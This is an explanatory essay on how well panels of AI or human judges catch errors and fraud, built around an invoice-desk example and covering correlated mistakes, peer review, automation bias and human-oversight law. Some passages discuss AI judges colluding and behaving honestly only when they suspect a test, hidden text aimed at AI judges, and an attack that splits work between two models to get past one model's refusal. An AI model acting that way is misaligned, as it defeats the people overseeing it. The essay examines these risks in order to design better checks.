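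Agreement is more useful on easier questions. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about finance and varied each one, for example by rewording it or reordering the options. When a model's answers stayed consistent, they were right about 94% of the time, compared with 66% when they did not. Keeping only the consistent answers would therefore cut the error rate by about a third. But because most answers were consistent, that group still contained 60% of all the wrong ones. The two models also shared consistent mistakes about three and a half times as often as they would if their errors were independent, so asking the second model would fail to catch many of them.

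Gorbett and colleagues found a way to catch some shared mistakes without an answer key. They gave two models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. The invoice desk could ask its judges in one message whether a bill exceeds the order and in another whether it does not. This check can't catch judges who accept the false claim and reject the true one. In different tests, it caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers.

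### A medical panel compared with doctors

The most favourable evidence comes from South African public hospitals. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of specialist doctors to diagnose 300 real cases and then score other diagnoses of the same patients, most of them made by AI models. A panel of three models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) scored the same diagnoses, using the specialists' own diagnosis and reasoning as a reference. Other pairs of specialists rescored 30 of the diagnoses using the same information as the models.

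The researchers counted a severe-risk error when the original doctors thought a diagnosis was dangerous and another judge rated it at least three points safer on a five-point scale. The AI panel made this error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, and the rescoring doctors on 16.7%.

The doctors' error rate depends on very few cases, probably 2 errors on 12 dangerous diagnoses, while the AI panel made 4 errors on about 95. Rouillard and colleagues still estimate a roughly 96% chance that the AI panel's true error rate is lower. A more basic problem is that the measure counts only errors of leniency. The models consistently gave lower scores than the doctors, and a strict judge will rarely call a dangerous diagnosis safe but may raise more false alarms. After the researchers corrected the scores for this strictness, the panel matched or beat the rescoring doctors on general measures of agreement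 with the original doctors.

One member of the panel, o3, made severe-risk errors on only 3.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, fewer than the panel did, so voting was not the reason for the low error rate. In eight cases, at least one model made such an error, and in five of those a majority did. Some of these errors were not really failures of judgement. In one case, the original doctors had overlooked a tuberculosis diagnosis. In another, their verdict depended on the patient's age, which nobody had given the models.

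The panel could also help doctors choose which cases to review. When it found a large safety gap between the hospital's diagnosis and those of AI models, the specialists were more likely to disagree with the hospital. A panel can be valuable for this even if it does no better than its best member, because it can read thousands of cases and the specialists can't.

### Judges that somebody wants to fool

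In all these tests, nobody wrote the sentence pairs or diagnoses to get past these particular judges. Kohli's panel was unanimously wrong on 29 of 1,000 MNLI items, which might be tolerable if such items turn up by chance. But a forger, or an agent with bad aims, would look for them. Shared mistakes make the search easier, because something that fools one judge will often fool the others, and an attacker may be able to practise on a publicly available model.

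Accuracy at grading is therefore a poor estimate of how well a panel would stop a system that is trying to mislead it. Gorbett and colleagues add that their test used fixed claims, and that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another model wrote.

Judges could also collude, for example by noticing that an invoice is forged and approving it anyway because doing so serves their own aims. This differs from a shared blind spot, which would make them all miss the forgery. A company can find blind spots by testing its judges on invoices already known to be genuine or forged, but colluding judges might answer honestly whenever they suspected a test.

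### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

A common argument holds that checks and balances between very capable AI systems must fail because the systems will side with each other against people. The engineer Eric Drexler disputed this in a report for an Oxford research institute (Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*) and again in an essay adapted from it, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Drexler treats collusion as something that needs favourable conditions, most of which the designer controls:

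| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| few systems are involved | many systems are involved |
| it works even if some refuse | one refusal ruins it |
| the systems have similar histories and aims | they have different histories and opposed aims |
| any two can communicate | information flows through a few narrow channels |
| they meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | each makes a single decision and sees little |
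| they all know how things stand | they lack shared knowledge of the situation |

Drexler argues that the conditions on the right are also good engineering. Competing systems produce better proposals, varied critics find more faults, and fixed models that handle each problem afresh give steadier results. At the invoice desk, one model could propose payments and several others, rewarded in training for finding faults in the proposals, could review them. None of the critics would see the others' verdicts or remember earlier invoices. Any one of them could stop a payment, and the proposer wouldn't know which of them would object. People would still make the important choices, after seeing the critics' objections.

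The main objection is that much more intelligent systems may find ways to cooperate that the designers have not thought of. If twenty such systems would all do better by working together than by exposing each other, it seems rash to assume that people can stop them from cooperating. They might not even need to communicate, since each could predict what the others would do from what it knows about how developers train models.

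Drexler would reply that the designer decides what each system gains, so a critic trained to find faults does better by reporting a forgery than by hiding it. But this assumes that training gave the critic the intended aim, and nobody can be sure it did. Neither side has proved its case. Some people who find Drexler persuasive about large, carefully designed groups still expect collusion between just two very capable systems, as when two models debate before a human judge.

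The research on shared mistakes weakens one part of Drexler's argument. Models from different companies often make similar mistakes, and more accurate models are more alike. Similar mistakes are not evidence of similar aims, but a designer who wants critics with truly different histories may not be able to find them. Different roles, narrow channels and a veto for every critic are easier to arrange, although the veto causes more false alarms.

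## How well panels of human judges work

People who work separately also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli's estimate that ten human annotators are worth four to six independent ones came from short questions about sentences. Researchers studying harder work, such as writing software, judging research and deciding appeals, have found that experts share mistakes, disagree at random and change their verdicts to match their colleagues'.

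### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several people or teams separately write the same program. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few ordinary programs can be very reliable together, for the same reason that independent jurors are in Condorcet's theorem.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more cases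 and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases if their failures had been independent. They actually failed together on 1,255 cases, including two where eight programs failed.

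Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered only one of the two angles at which this happens. Programs from one university shared failures with programs from the other, so a common teacher can't explain them. Experience didn't prevent the mistakes either, since a programmer who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory made several of the same ones as others.

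Voting still helped. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) used the same data to compare single programs with every group of three. On average, a majority of three failed 19 times less often than a single program. But if programs with these failure rates had failed independently, the improvement would have been roughly 640 times. Anyone who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

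### Why hard cases produce shared mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee had explained how this can happen a year earlier, in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*. They defined the difficulty of an input as the chance that a newly written program fails on it. For two programs written independently by the same method:

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

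The first term is what people expect if they assume independence. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely in practice.

Suppose 1% of invoices are hard, and each clerk gets hard ones wrong 10% of the time and the rest always right. Each clerk is then wrong on one invoice in 1,000. Two clerks are both wrong on one in 10,000 (1% × 10% × 10%), a hundred times as often as if their mistakes were independent (one in a million). This happens even if nothing but the difficulty of the invoices connects their mistakes.

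The result is less discouraging if the judges use different methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, extends the formula to two methods, A and B:

chance that both fail = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair can then do even better than two independent programs, as Popov and Littlewood (2004) point out in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. For example, one clerk might examine the invoice while another phones the supplier. A skilful forgery is hard for the first clerk to detect and easy for the second, and a supplier who never answers the phone causes trouble only for the second.

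### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They thought that its student programmers had worked too casually, that the testing was inadequate, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. In their own study of six programs, the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair.

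Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Many of the shared failures in their experiment arose that way. They cited a NASA study that also found that failures were not independent, in 20 programs written by a method close to the one their critics recommended.

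Knight and Leveson had the stronger case, but they had shown only that nobody should assume programs fail independently, which leaves open how much voting helps. The benefit seems to vary a great deal. In the NASA data, groups of three failed 2 to 64 times less often than single programs, depending on the test conditions, and the improvement was generally smaller when the programs were more reliable. Knight and Leveson's data showed roughly the opposite trend.

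A company could instead measure its own panel's reliability, but measuring rare failures takes a long time. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) calculate that a system must handle about 46,000 cases without a failure before anyone can be 99% confident that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. For the much lower failure rates that aircraft need, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence.

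*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

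The agents wrote in three programming languages, but this variety hardly helped. Shape of Code counts the shared failures within each language, and the totals imply that at least 416 of the 429 cases caused two or more programs to fail in every language. Ron and colleagues trace many of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused their students' shared faults. But ambiguous instructions are a shared source of error, and hiring more programmers to follow them won't help.

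### Two committees, one paper

Many panels have to judge quality, which is less clear-cut than whether a program gives the right answer, and even experts may disagree about it. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, measured this disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
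| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | about half |

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the 2021 experiment and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The reviewers did not know that a second committee existed. Counting disagreements over borderline papers as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, every member of one committee wanted to accept and every member of the other wanted to reject, so an author who saw only one set of reviews would have seen no reason to doubt the verdict.

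The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. They agreed more about the weaker papers, most of which they both rejected.

These disagreements are noise, meaning that verdicts vary with who happens to judge. Noise differs from bias, an error that pushes all the judges in the same direction. If judges give scores and their noise is independent, then:

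average squared error of a panel = bias² + noise²/n

When judges score independently, the average squared error of a panel's mean score is bias² + noise²/n, where bias is the judges' average error, noise is the typical spread of their scores, and n is the number of judges. Suppose reviewers mark unfashionable research one point too low on average, and their scores vary by about two points. The average squared error is 5 (1 + 4) with one reviewer, 2 with four, and 1.1 with forty. Adding reviewers can remove almost all the noise, but the panel's score will still be one point too low on average.

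An experiment with two committees can reveal noise but not a bias that both committees share. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of committees that accept papers according to the number of references in them. The committees would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, estimated that after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in scores was noise from individual reviewers' personal opinions. The other half came from what reviewers have in common, which includes both real insight and prejudice.

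Telling insight from prejudice requires comparing the judges' verdicts with what happened later. Cortes and Lawrence counted how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years on. Among accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers recognised poor papers well but struggled to recognise good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but the result fits the committees' trouble with outstanding papers. It is also fairly encouraging for panels meant to stop bad work, since they don't need to find the best.

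### Judges who change their votes

NeurIPS kept its two committees apart. The judges on a court sit together, and their colleagues affect how they vote.

Most US federal appeals go to panels of three judges, whom the courts assign at random. This allowed Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, to compare how similar judges vote when they sit with different colleagues. They studied controversial subjects such as sex discrimination and environmental regulation, and used the party of the president who appointed a judge as a rough guide to the judge's politics.

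| Members of the panel | Liberal rulings |
|---|---|
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% |
| Two Democratic, one Republican | 50% |
| One Democratic, two Republican | 39% |
| Three Republican appointees | 34% |

Individual Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time, and Republican appointees 38%. Panels of three Democratic appointees made liberal rulings 61% of the time, but the figure would have been about 51% if judges had voted at their individual rates regardless of their colleagues. Panels with two Democratic appointees and one Republican appointee made liberal rulings 50% of the time, although the two Democratic appointees could outvote the third judge. In many of these subjects, the party that appointed a judge's two colleagues predicted the judge's vote at least as well as the party that appointed the judge.

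Sunstein and colleagues suggest several reasons. A judge who is alone in disagreeing may be persuaded, or may decide that writing a dissent isn't worth the trouble. Judges who already agree may push each other towards a more extreme view. A lone judge from the other party may point out that the majority is about to ignore established law. The voting records can't show how much each of these contributes. They also can't show which rulings were correct, so some of the changed votes may have been improvements.

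The effect does not appear in every kind of case. In criminal appeals, the two groups of judges voted alike. In abortion and death-penalty cases, the groups voted differently, but colleagues did not seem to influence how a judge voted. Discussion may have little effect on people whose minds are firmly made up.

### What discussion adds and what it removes

Discussion can make a panel much better or somewhat worse, depending on whether the judges follow the best argument or the first one they hear. The three independent judges in the earlier example, each right 70% of the time, reach the right verdict 78.4% of the time if they vote without talking. If two of them always adopt the view of whoever speaks first, the panel is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. If any judge who is right can always convince the others, the panel fails only when all three are wrong, so it is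 right 97.3% of the time.

Discussion seems to have changed little at NeurIPS. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw their reviews and 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. If discussion had brought both committees closer to the truth about each paper, their scores should have agreed noticeably more.

Groups also tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this by giving each member of a group some facts that all the others have and some that nobody else has, so that the group can find the best answer only by combining them. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 review of 65 such studies found that these groups were eight times less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had every fact. Discussion should help most when judges know different things, but they then have to make an effort to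 mention what the others don't know.

### When extra guards reduce security

So far, adding judges has at worst done little good, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that it can do harm. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan agreed that more guards might help but described three ways they could backfire.

An extra guard can add danger. If one guard in 1,000 would help thieves, and any guard could do so alone, the chance of having at least one such guard is about 1% with ten guards and about 9.5% with a hundred. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. This risk arises only where each guard can do harm alone, so an extra manager who can block payments but not make them doesn't add to it.

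People may also do less when they think someone else will act. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Suppose a single guard reports 90% of intruders. If a second guard joins and both relax so that each reports only 60%, together they will miss 16% of intruders, compared with 10% before, even if their lapses are independent.

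Finally, a backup can encourage people to take more risks. Each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber rings to keep in hot gas. Before the Challenger launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. Managers at the company that made the boosters approved the launch, partly because they expected the second ring to hold if the first did not. But the cold affected both rings, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

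Sagan's examples show that these things can happen, but not how often. Most extra checks probably help, but a company that counts each new check as full protection will overestimate its safety.

### The live missiles at Minot

An accident three years after Sagan's article shows how a series of checks can fail together. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared twelve cruise missiles to be flown to Barksdale base in Louisiana for retirement. The missiles hung from two pylons, six on each, and all should have carried dummy warheads. Planners had changed which pylons would go, but the crew collected one from the earlier plan, and its six missiles still had nuclear warheads.

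Several required checks could have revealed the mistake:

1. The airmen in the storage building should have inspected the missiles on both pylons, but they did not do so properly.
2. The crew that attached the pylons to a trailer should have inspected them again, but went ahead without a full check.
3. The control centre for weapons should have looked up the pylons in its records, which would have shown that one was not ready.
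4. The bomber's navigator should have inspected all twelve missiles, but checked only the side with the dummies.

The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the usual guard for nuclear weapons and flew to Louisiana the next morning. It sat at Barksdale for hours before a crew noticed the warheads that evening. For about a day and a half, nobody knew they were missing. The Air Force said the weapons were never armed and airmen always had custody of them, but a thief could have reached them much more easily than usual.

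If each of the four checks failed independently 5% of the time, all four would fail in one transfer out of 160,000, and Minot had made nowhere near that many. Either people were skipping checks much more than 5% of the time, or they were skipping them for a common reason. Investigators found signs of both. Discipline at the base had declined over years, staff had replaced the formal schedule with an informal one, and they kept live and dummy missiles in the same storage building.

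Sagan's point about people relying on each other probably applies too. Everyone who handled the missiles after the first inspection had a reason to think that somebody had already checked them. The belief that the warheads were dummies also removed other protections, because the two-person rule and the armed guards are for nuclear weapons and everyone was sure that none were present.

One accident can't show how often such checks fail, and people study this one because so many failed at once. The crew at Barksdale, the last check, did catch the mistake, but only after the flight was over, so they were a poor substitute for the earlier checks.

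### Verdicts before discussion

The simplest way to keep judges independent is to have each one reach a verdict before hearing the others. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students in Zurich estimated facts such as crime figures and could revise their estimates several times. When the students saw each other's answers, their estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students grew more confident.

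Hospitals often have two nurses check a medicine, but the second check may not be independent. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. When the rules required a double check, nurses nearly always did one, but the first nurse usually told the second what to expect. These checks led to no fewer errors than a single check. If the second nurse had calculated the dose alone, the two could have compared their answers.

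Judges can reach separate verdicts first and still discuss them afterwards. In a study published in 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested this on a crowd of more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires. People first answered questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. Each group could combine what its members knew, and keeping the groups separate prevented one persuasive person from misleading everybody. The questions were factual and no one was trying to deceive the crowd, so the benefit might be smaller when a panel has to detect deception, such as a forged invoice.

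### Different kinds of expertise

Varied expertise helps most when a judge knows something that the person under review does not. In a 1999 study, Lucian Leape and colleagues had a pharmacist join the doctors' rounds in an intensive care unit in Boston. Harm from preventable prescribing errors fell by 66%, from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days, but did not fall in a similar unit without the pharmacist. Doctors accepted nearly all of the pharmacist's suggestions. The study tested only one pharmacist in one unit, but the result fits Littlewood and Miller's formula, because a pharmacist may easily spot a dangerous combination of drugs that is hard for a busy doctor to notice.

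A specialist can also reduce a panel's independence. Miller and Curry found in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals* that judges who sit with a specialist in the relevant area of law are especially likely to vote in line with the specialist's ideology. There is some evidence that specialists vote more ideologically than other judges, so their colleagues may be adopting their politics along with their expertise. Asking the specialist to speak last would let the others form a view first, though they might still change it.

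### Personal responsibility

People are less likely to leave work to others when each person's contribution is visible. In experiments by Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Latané in 1981, people shouted less loudly in a group than alone, but the difference disappeared when they believed the experimenters could measure each person's noise. A 1993 review of 78 studies by Steven Karau and Williams found the same pattern across many kinds of task.

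A 2007 experiment by Lotte Scholten and colleagues is closer to the work of a panel than shouting is, since shouting takes effort but little judgement. The researchers told some groups they would have to explain how they reached their decision. These groups made more use of facts that only one member knew and chose the best option more often.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that people think more carefully if they expect to justify their reasoning to someone whose opinion they do not know. If they know that person's opinion, they tend to adopt it. The invoice desk's three managers should therefore each sign a separate verdict with reasons, and the finance director should not tell them beforehand which payments look fine.

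## Combining the methods, with a person as the last check

A company can combine the three methods. To handle invoices, it could pick a model that knows little about hacking, let only a simple program access the bank account, have a panel of models examine the payments and give a manager the final decision. Developers of powerful AI systems combine protections similarly, hoping that each will stop what the others miss. How well this works depends on how the methods affect each other and how carefully the manager checks the payments.

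### How one method changes another

Architectural restrictions often make judging easier. A model that writes out its reasoning gives a judge more to check than the payment alone. An agent that can only fill in a form with five fields gives the judge five things to verify instead of an open-ended list of actions. If the program at the bank holds every payment until the judges have voted, they can still stop a bad one.

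Other restrictions make it harder for the judges to detect fraud. A forged invoice can carry hidden text aimed at the judges as well as the agent, so the company might show them only the five fields. That would protect them from the hidden text, but it would also keep them from seeing the blurred logo that reveals the forgery. Judges who forget each invoice after voting have less chance to collude, but they will not notice when someone splits one large bill into six small ones, so a person or ordinary software has to add up the payments to each supplier.

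Combining models can also undo a capability limit, as Karnofsky warned. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a team in which a slow system considers hundreds of possibilities for every line of code, a fast one learns to imitate its choices, and others summarise the results or assign the work.

In 2024, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether an attacker could combine two models to produce code with a security hole. The stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, usually refused, and the weaker one, Llama 2 70B, was willing but not very competent. So they had the strong model write sound code and the weak one add the flaw. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone managed more than 3%. A company that has bought an agent with no knowledge of hacking should therefore test it together with every other model the agent can consult.

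Capability limits cause the most trouble when the limited model is a judge. A weak judge is easier to trust because it is less able to plan a deception. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues relied on this in 2023 when they had GPT-3.5 rate programs by the stronger GPT-4 for signs of sabotage, so that people needed to inspect only the most suspicious ones. But a weak judge also misses problems it can't understand. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues argue in *JudgeBench* (2025) that more advanced models need stronger judges. When they asked GPT-4o to pick the correct one of two answers to difficult questions, it did only slightly better than guessing.

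A judge that lacks knowledge has the same problem as one that lacks ability. If it never learned how break-ins work, it will struggle to recognise one. It is probably better to pair an ignorant agent with a knowledgeable judge that can do nothing except block the payment. Restricting the judge's actions in this way makes up for not limiting its knowledge.

### A judge no better than the agent

A weak judge is also of limited use for finding out how good the agent is. Suppose the company wants to know what share of the agent's decisions are right. An auditor can settle any case by phoning the supplier, but this is slow, so the company would like an AI judge to do most of the marking. The judge will be biased, and the usual remedy is to have the auditor mark a small sample too, and correct for the difference:

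estimated share right = judge's average on many decisions + average of (auditor's mark − judge's mark) on the audited sample

If the judge passes 94% of 10,000 decisions, and on a separate sample of 200 it passes 95% while the auditor passes 91%, subtracting the 4-point gap from 94% gives an estimate of 90%. This estimate is correct on average, but the small sample leaves it uncertain.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much a judge can help. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. For yes-or-no marks on a random sample, no unbiased method can reduce the amount of auditing by more than this factor:

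largest possible saving = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the agent, ρ² is at most one half, so using the judge can at most halve the number of audited decisions a company needs. A company that would have needed 1,000 still needs at least 500, even if the judge marks a million other decisions for free.

The limit makes sense because a good agent makes few mistakes, so a less accurate judge makes more mistakes than there are bad decisions to find. Say the agent gets 50 decisions in 1,000 wrong and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. Even if the judge flags all 50 bad decisions, it also flags 100 good ones, so two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. By the formula, this judge would reduce the number of audits only from 1,000 to about 700.

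A high rate of agreement with the auditor doesn't show that a judge is reliable, because a judge that approved everything would agree with the auditor 95% of the time here without catching any problems.

In tests on exam questions and chatbot replies, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving was usually well below a factor of two. With yes-or-no marks, it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities helped a little. More verdicts from the same judge don't fix the problem, and may not even improve a simple ranking. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a test in which a cheap model looked for the best items in a list. Choosing its comparisons more cleverly raised the share it found only from 0.50 to 0.51 unless the researchers also corrected its bias.

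The ceiling rises from two to eight if the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the agent. This can happen even with a very strong agent when checking is much easier than doing, as it is for matching an order number but not for deciding whether a supplier's explanation for a late change of bank account is honest. The theorem is about measurement, so a judge that can't save much auditing may still block some bad payments. It also applies to any biased marker, including people who are less accurate than the agent they are marking.

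### Three layers at the invoice desk

Suppose the company uses three layers of checks to avoid paying forged invoices. A program compares each payment with the purchase orders and the list of approved accounts, a panel of models examines it, and a manager decides whether to approve it. The company tests each layer separately on old forgeries and finds that each lets through 10% of them.

If the layers were independent, only 0.1% of forgeries would get past all three. With 20 forgeries a month, one would succeed about every four years. But the forgeries that reach the panel are not a fair sample. They are the ones good enough to get past the program. Suppose the panel lets through 50% of those, and the manager lets through 60% of what the panel passes:

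10% × 50% × 60% = 3%

One forgery now succeeds about every seven weeks, which is 30 times as often. The individual tests were accurate. The panel does let through 10% of all forgeries, but that 10% includes half of the forgeries the program misses. The company can discover the 50% and the 60% only by testing each later layer on forgeries that have already got past the earlier ones.

The rates rise because the first layer removes the easy cases. The layers may also share a cause of error, such as the same altered supplier record, and each judge may check less carefully because the others are also checking. A third layer of a different kind can catch much more. If the manager phoned suppliers on a number already on file, and this let through only 10% of what the panel passed, the total would fall from 3% to 0.5%.

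A layer can also be absent. Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anyone who estimated the combined protection by multiplying across layers would have wrongly included these classifiers.

### People who trust the machine

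It is fair to assume that a manager lets through 60% of the forgeries, because people often perform about this badly after seeing a machine's assessment. Psychologists call it automation bias when people act on an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or stop looking for problems the machine has not flagged.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed both errors in a 1999 study of students doing a simulated flying task. Some students had only their gauges, and others also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

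Wrong suggestions from AI can mislead experts too. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced gave the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong.

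Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help either. When Skitka and colleagues repeated the flying task in 2000 with crews of two, the crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. Warning people about automation bias made them follow fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't report.

When the earlier layers work well, the manager's job gets even harder, because people are bad at spotting things they rarely see. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. At the invoice desk, the program and the panel leave about one forgery a month among nearly 10,000 invoices.

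Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a broader 2024 review and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. So as agents improve, a person with the power to overrule them may lower accuracy on ordinary cases. That isn't a decisive reason to remove the person, since the experiments mostly concerned honest mistakes and the manager is also there in case the agent is dishonest. But the benefit then has to come from catching rare, serious failures, which is what people find hardest.

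### More cases than anyone can read

If the manager spent two minutes on each of 10,000 invoices, checking would take 333 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. In the layered example, the manager stops 0.4 forgeries a month, which saves $2,000, or $6 per hour of checking. A company wouldn't pay for that, so it would either drop the check or keep it in name only and give the manager much less time.

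The second outcome happens in practice. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims that a computer program had picked out. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little time to review one. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payment for routine care.

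The company can instead send the manager only some of the invoices. If it sends the ones the panel flagged, fraud is common enough among them to keep the manager alert, and the manager can release honest invoices that the panel stopped by mistake. But this doesn't catch forgeries the panel missed. To catch those, the manager has to check invoices the panel passed, and can check only a few of them properly, such as the largest ones and a random sample of the rest.

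Airports partly make up for the rarity of real weapons by having X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a harmless bag. This keeps screeners looking and shows how often they miss one. A company could likewise slip forged invoices into the manager's queue, with a safeguard to stop any that the manager approves. It could then measure the manager's miss rate.

### What the rules on human oversight require

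Governments often respond to worries about AI by requiring a person to be involved. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people cannot do what most of these policies require of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because an agency can cite human oversight to justify an algorithm it should not be using, then blame the person overseeing the algorithm when it fails.

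Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public could then review the case. This would be slow, but the experiments on automation bias support his main point that a person's presence is not by itself evidence of safety.

The EU AI Act goes further than many of the policies Green criticised. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. Under the Act, they should also remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as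 a face, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. These duties are now due to apply from December 2027. Paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company probably wouldn't have to meet them.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that the Act assumes oversight works without giving evidence or clearly defining what it requires, and leaves standards bodies to fill the gap. They distinguish control from oversight, which the law tends to treat as the same thing. Control is used before or during an event to prevent failures. Oversight means monitoring, often after the event, to find failures so that someone can correct them or stop them from recurring, and it can prevent harm only if it leads to control.

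Manheim and Homewood argue that for supervision to be real, the person must understand the system well enough to notice when it fails, and must be able to step in before the harm is done. Many arrangements don't meet these conditions. Some systems act too fast for anyone to intervene. Others produce work whose effects nobody understands in time. Their example is AI-written changes to complex software, which even its programmers often don't fully understand. Sometimes the designers included a person only to meet a formal requirement.

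They also point out that further review, including review by a panel, can correct a reviewer's occasional slips but can't make up for a lack of the understanding needed to recognise the failure at all. For example, three managers who have never heard of a certain kind of fraud are no more likely to spot it than one.

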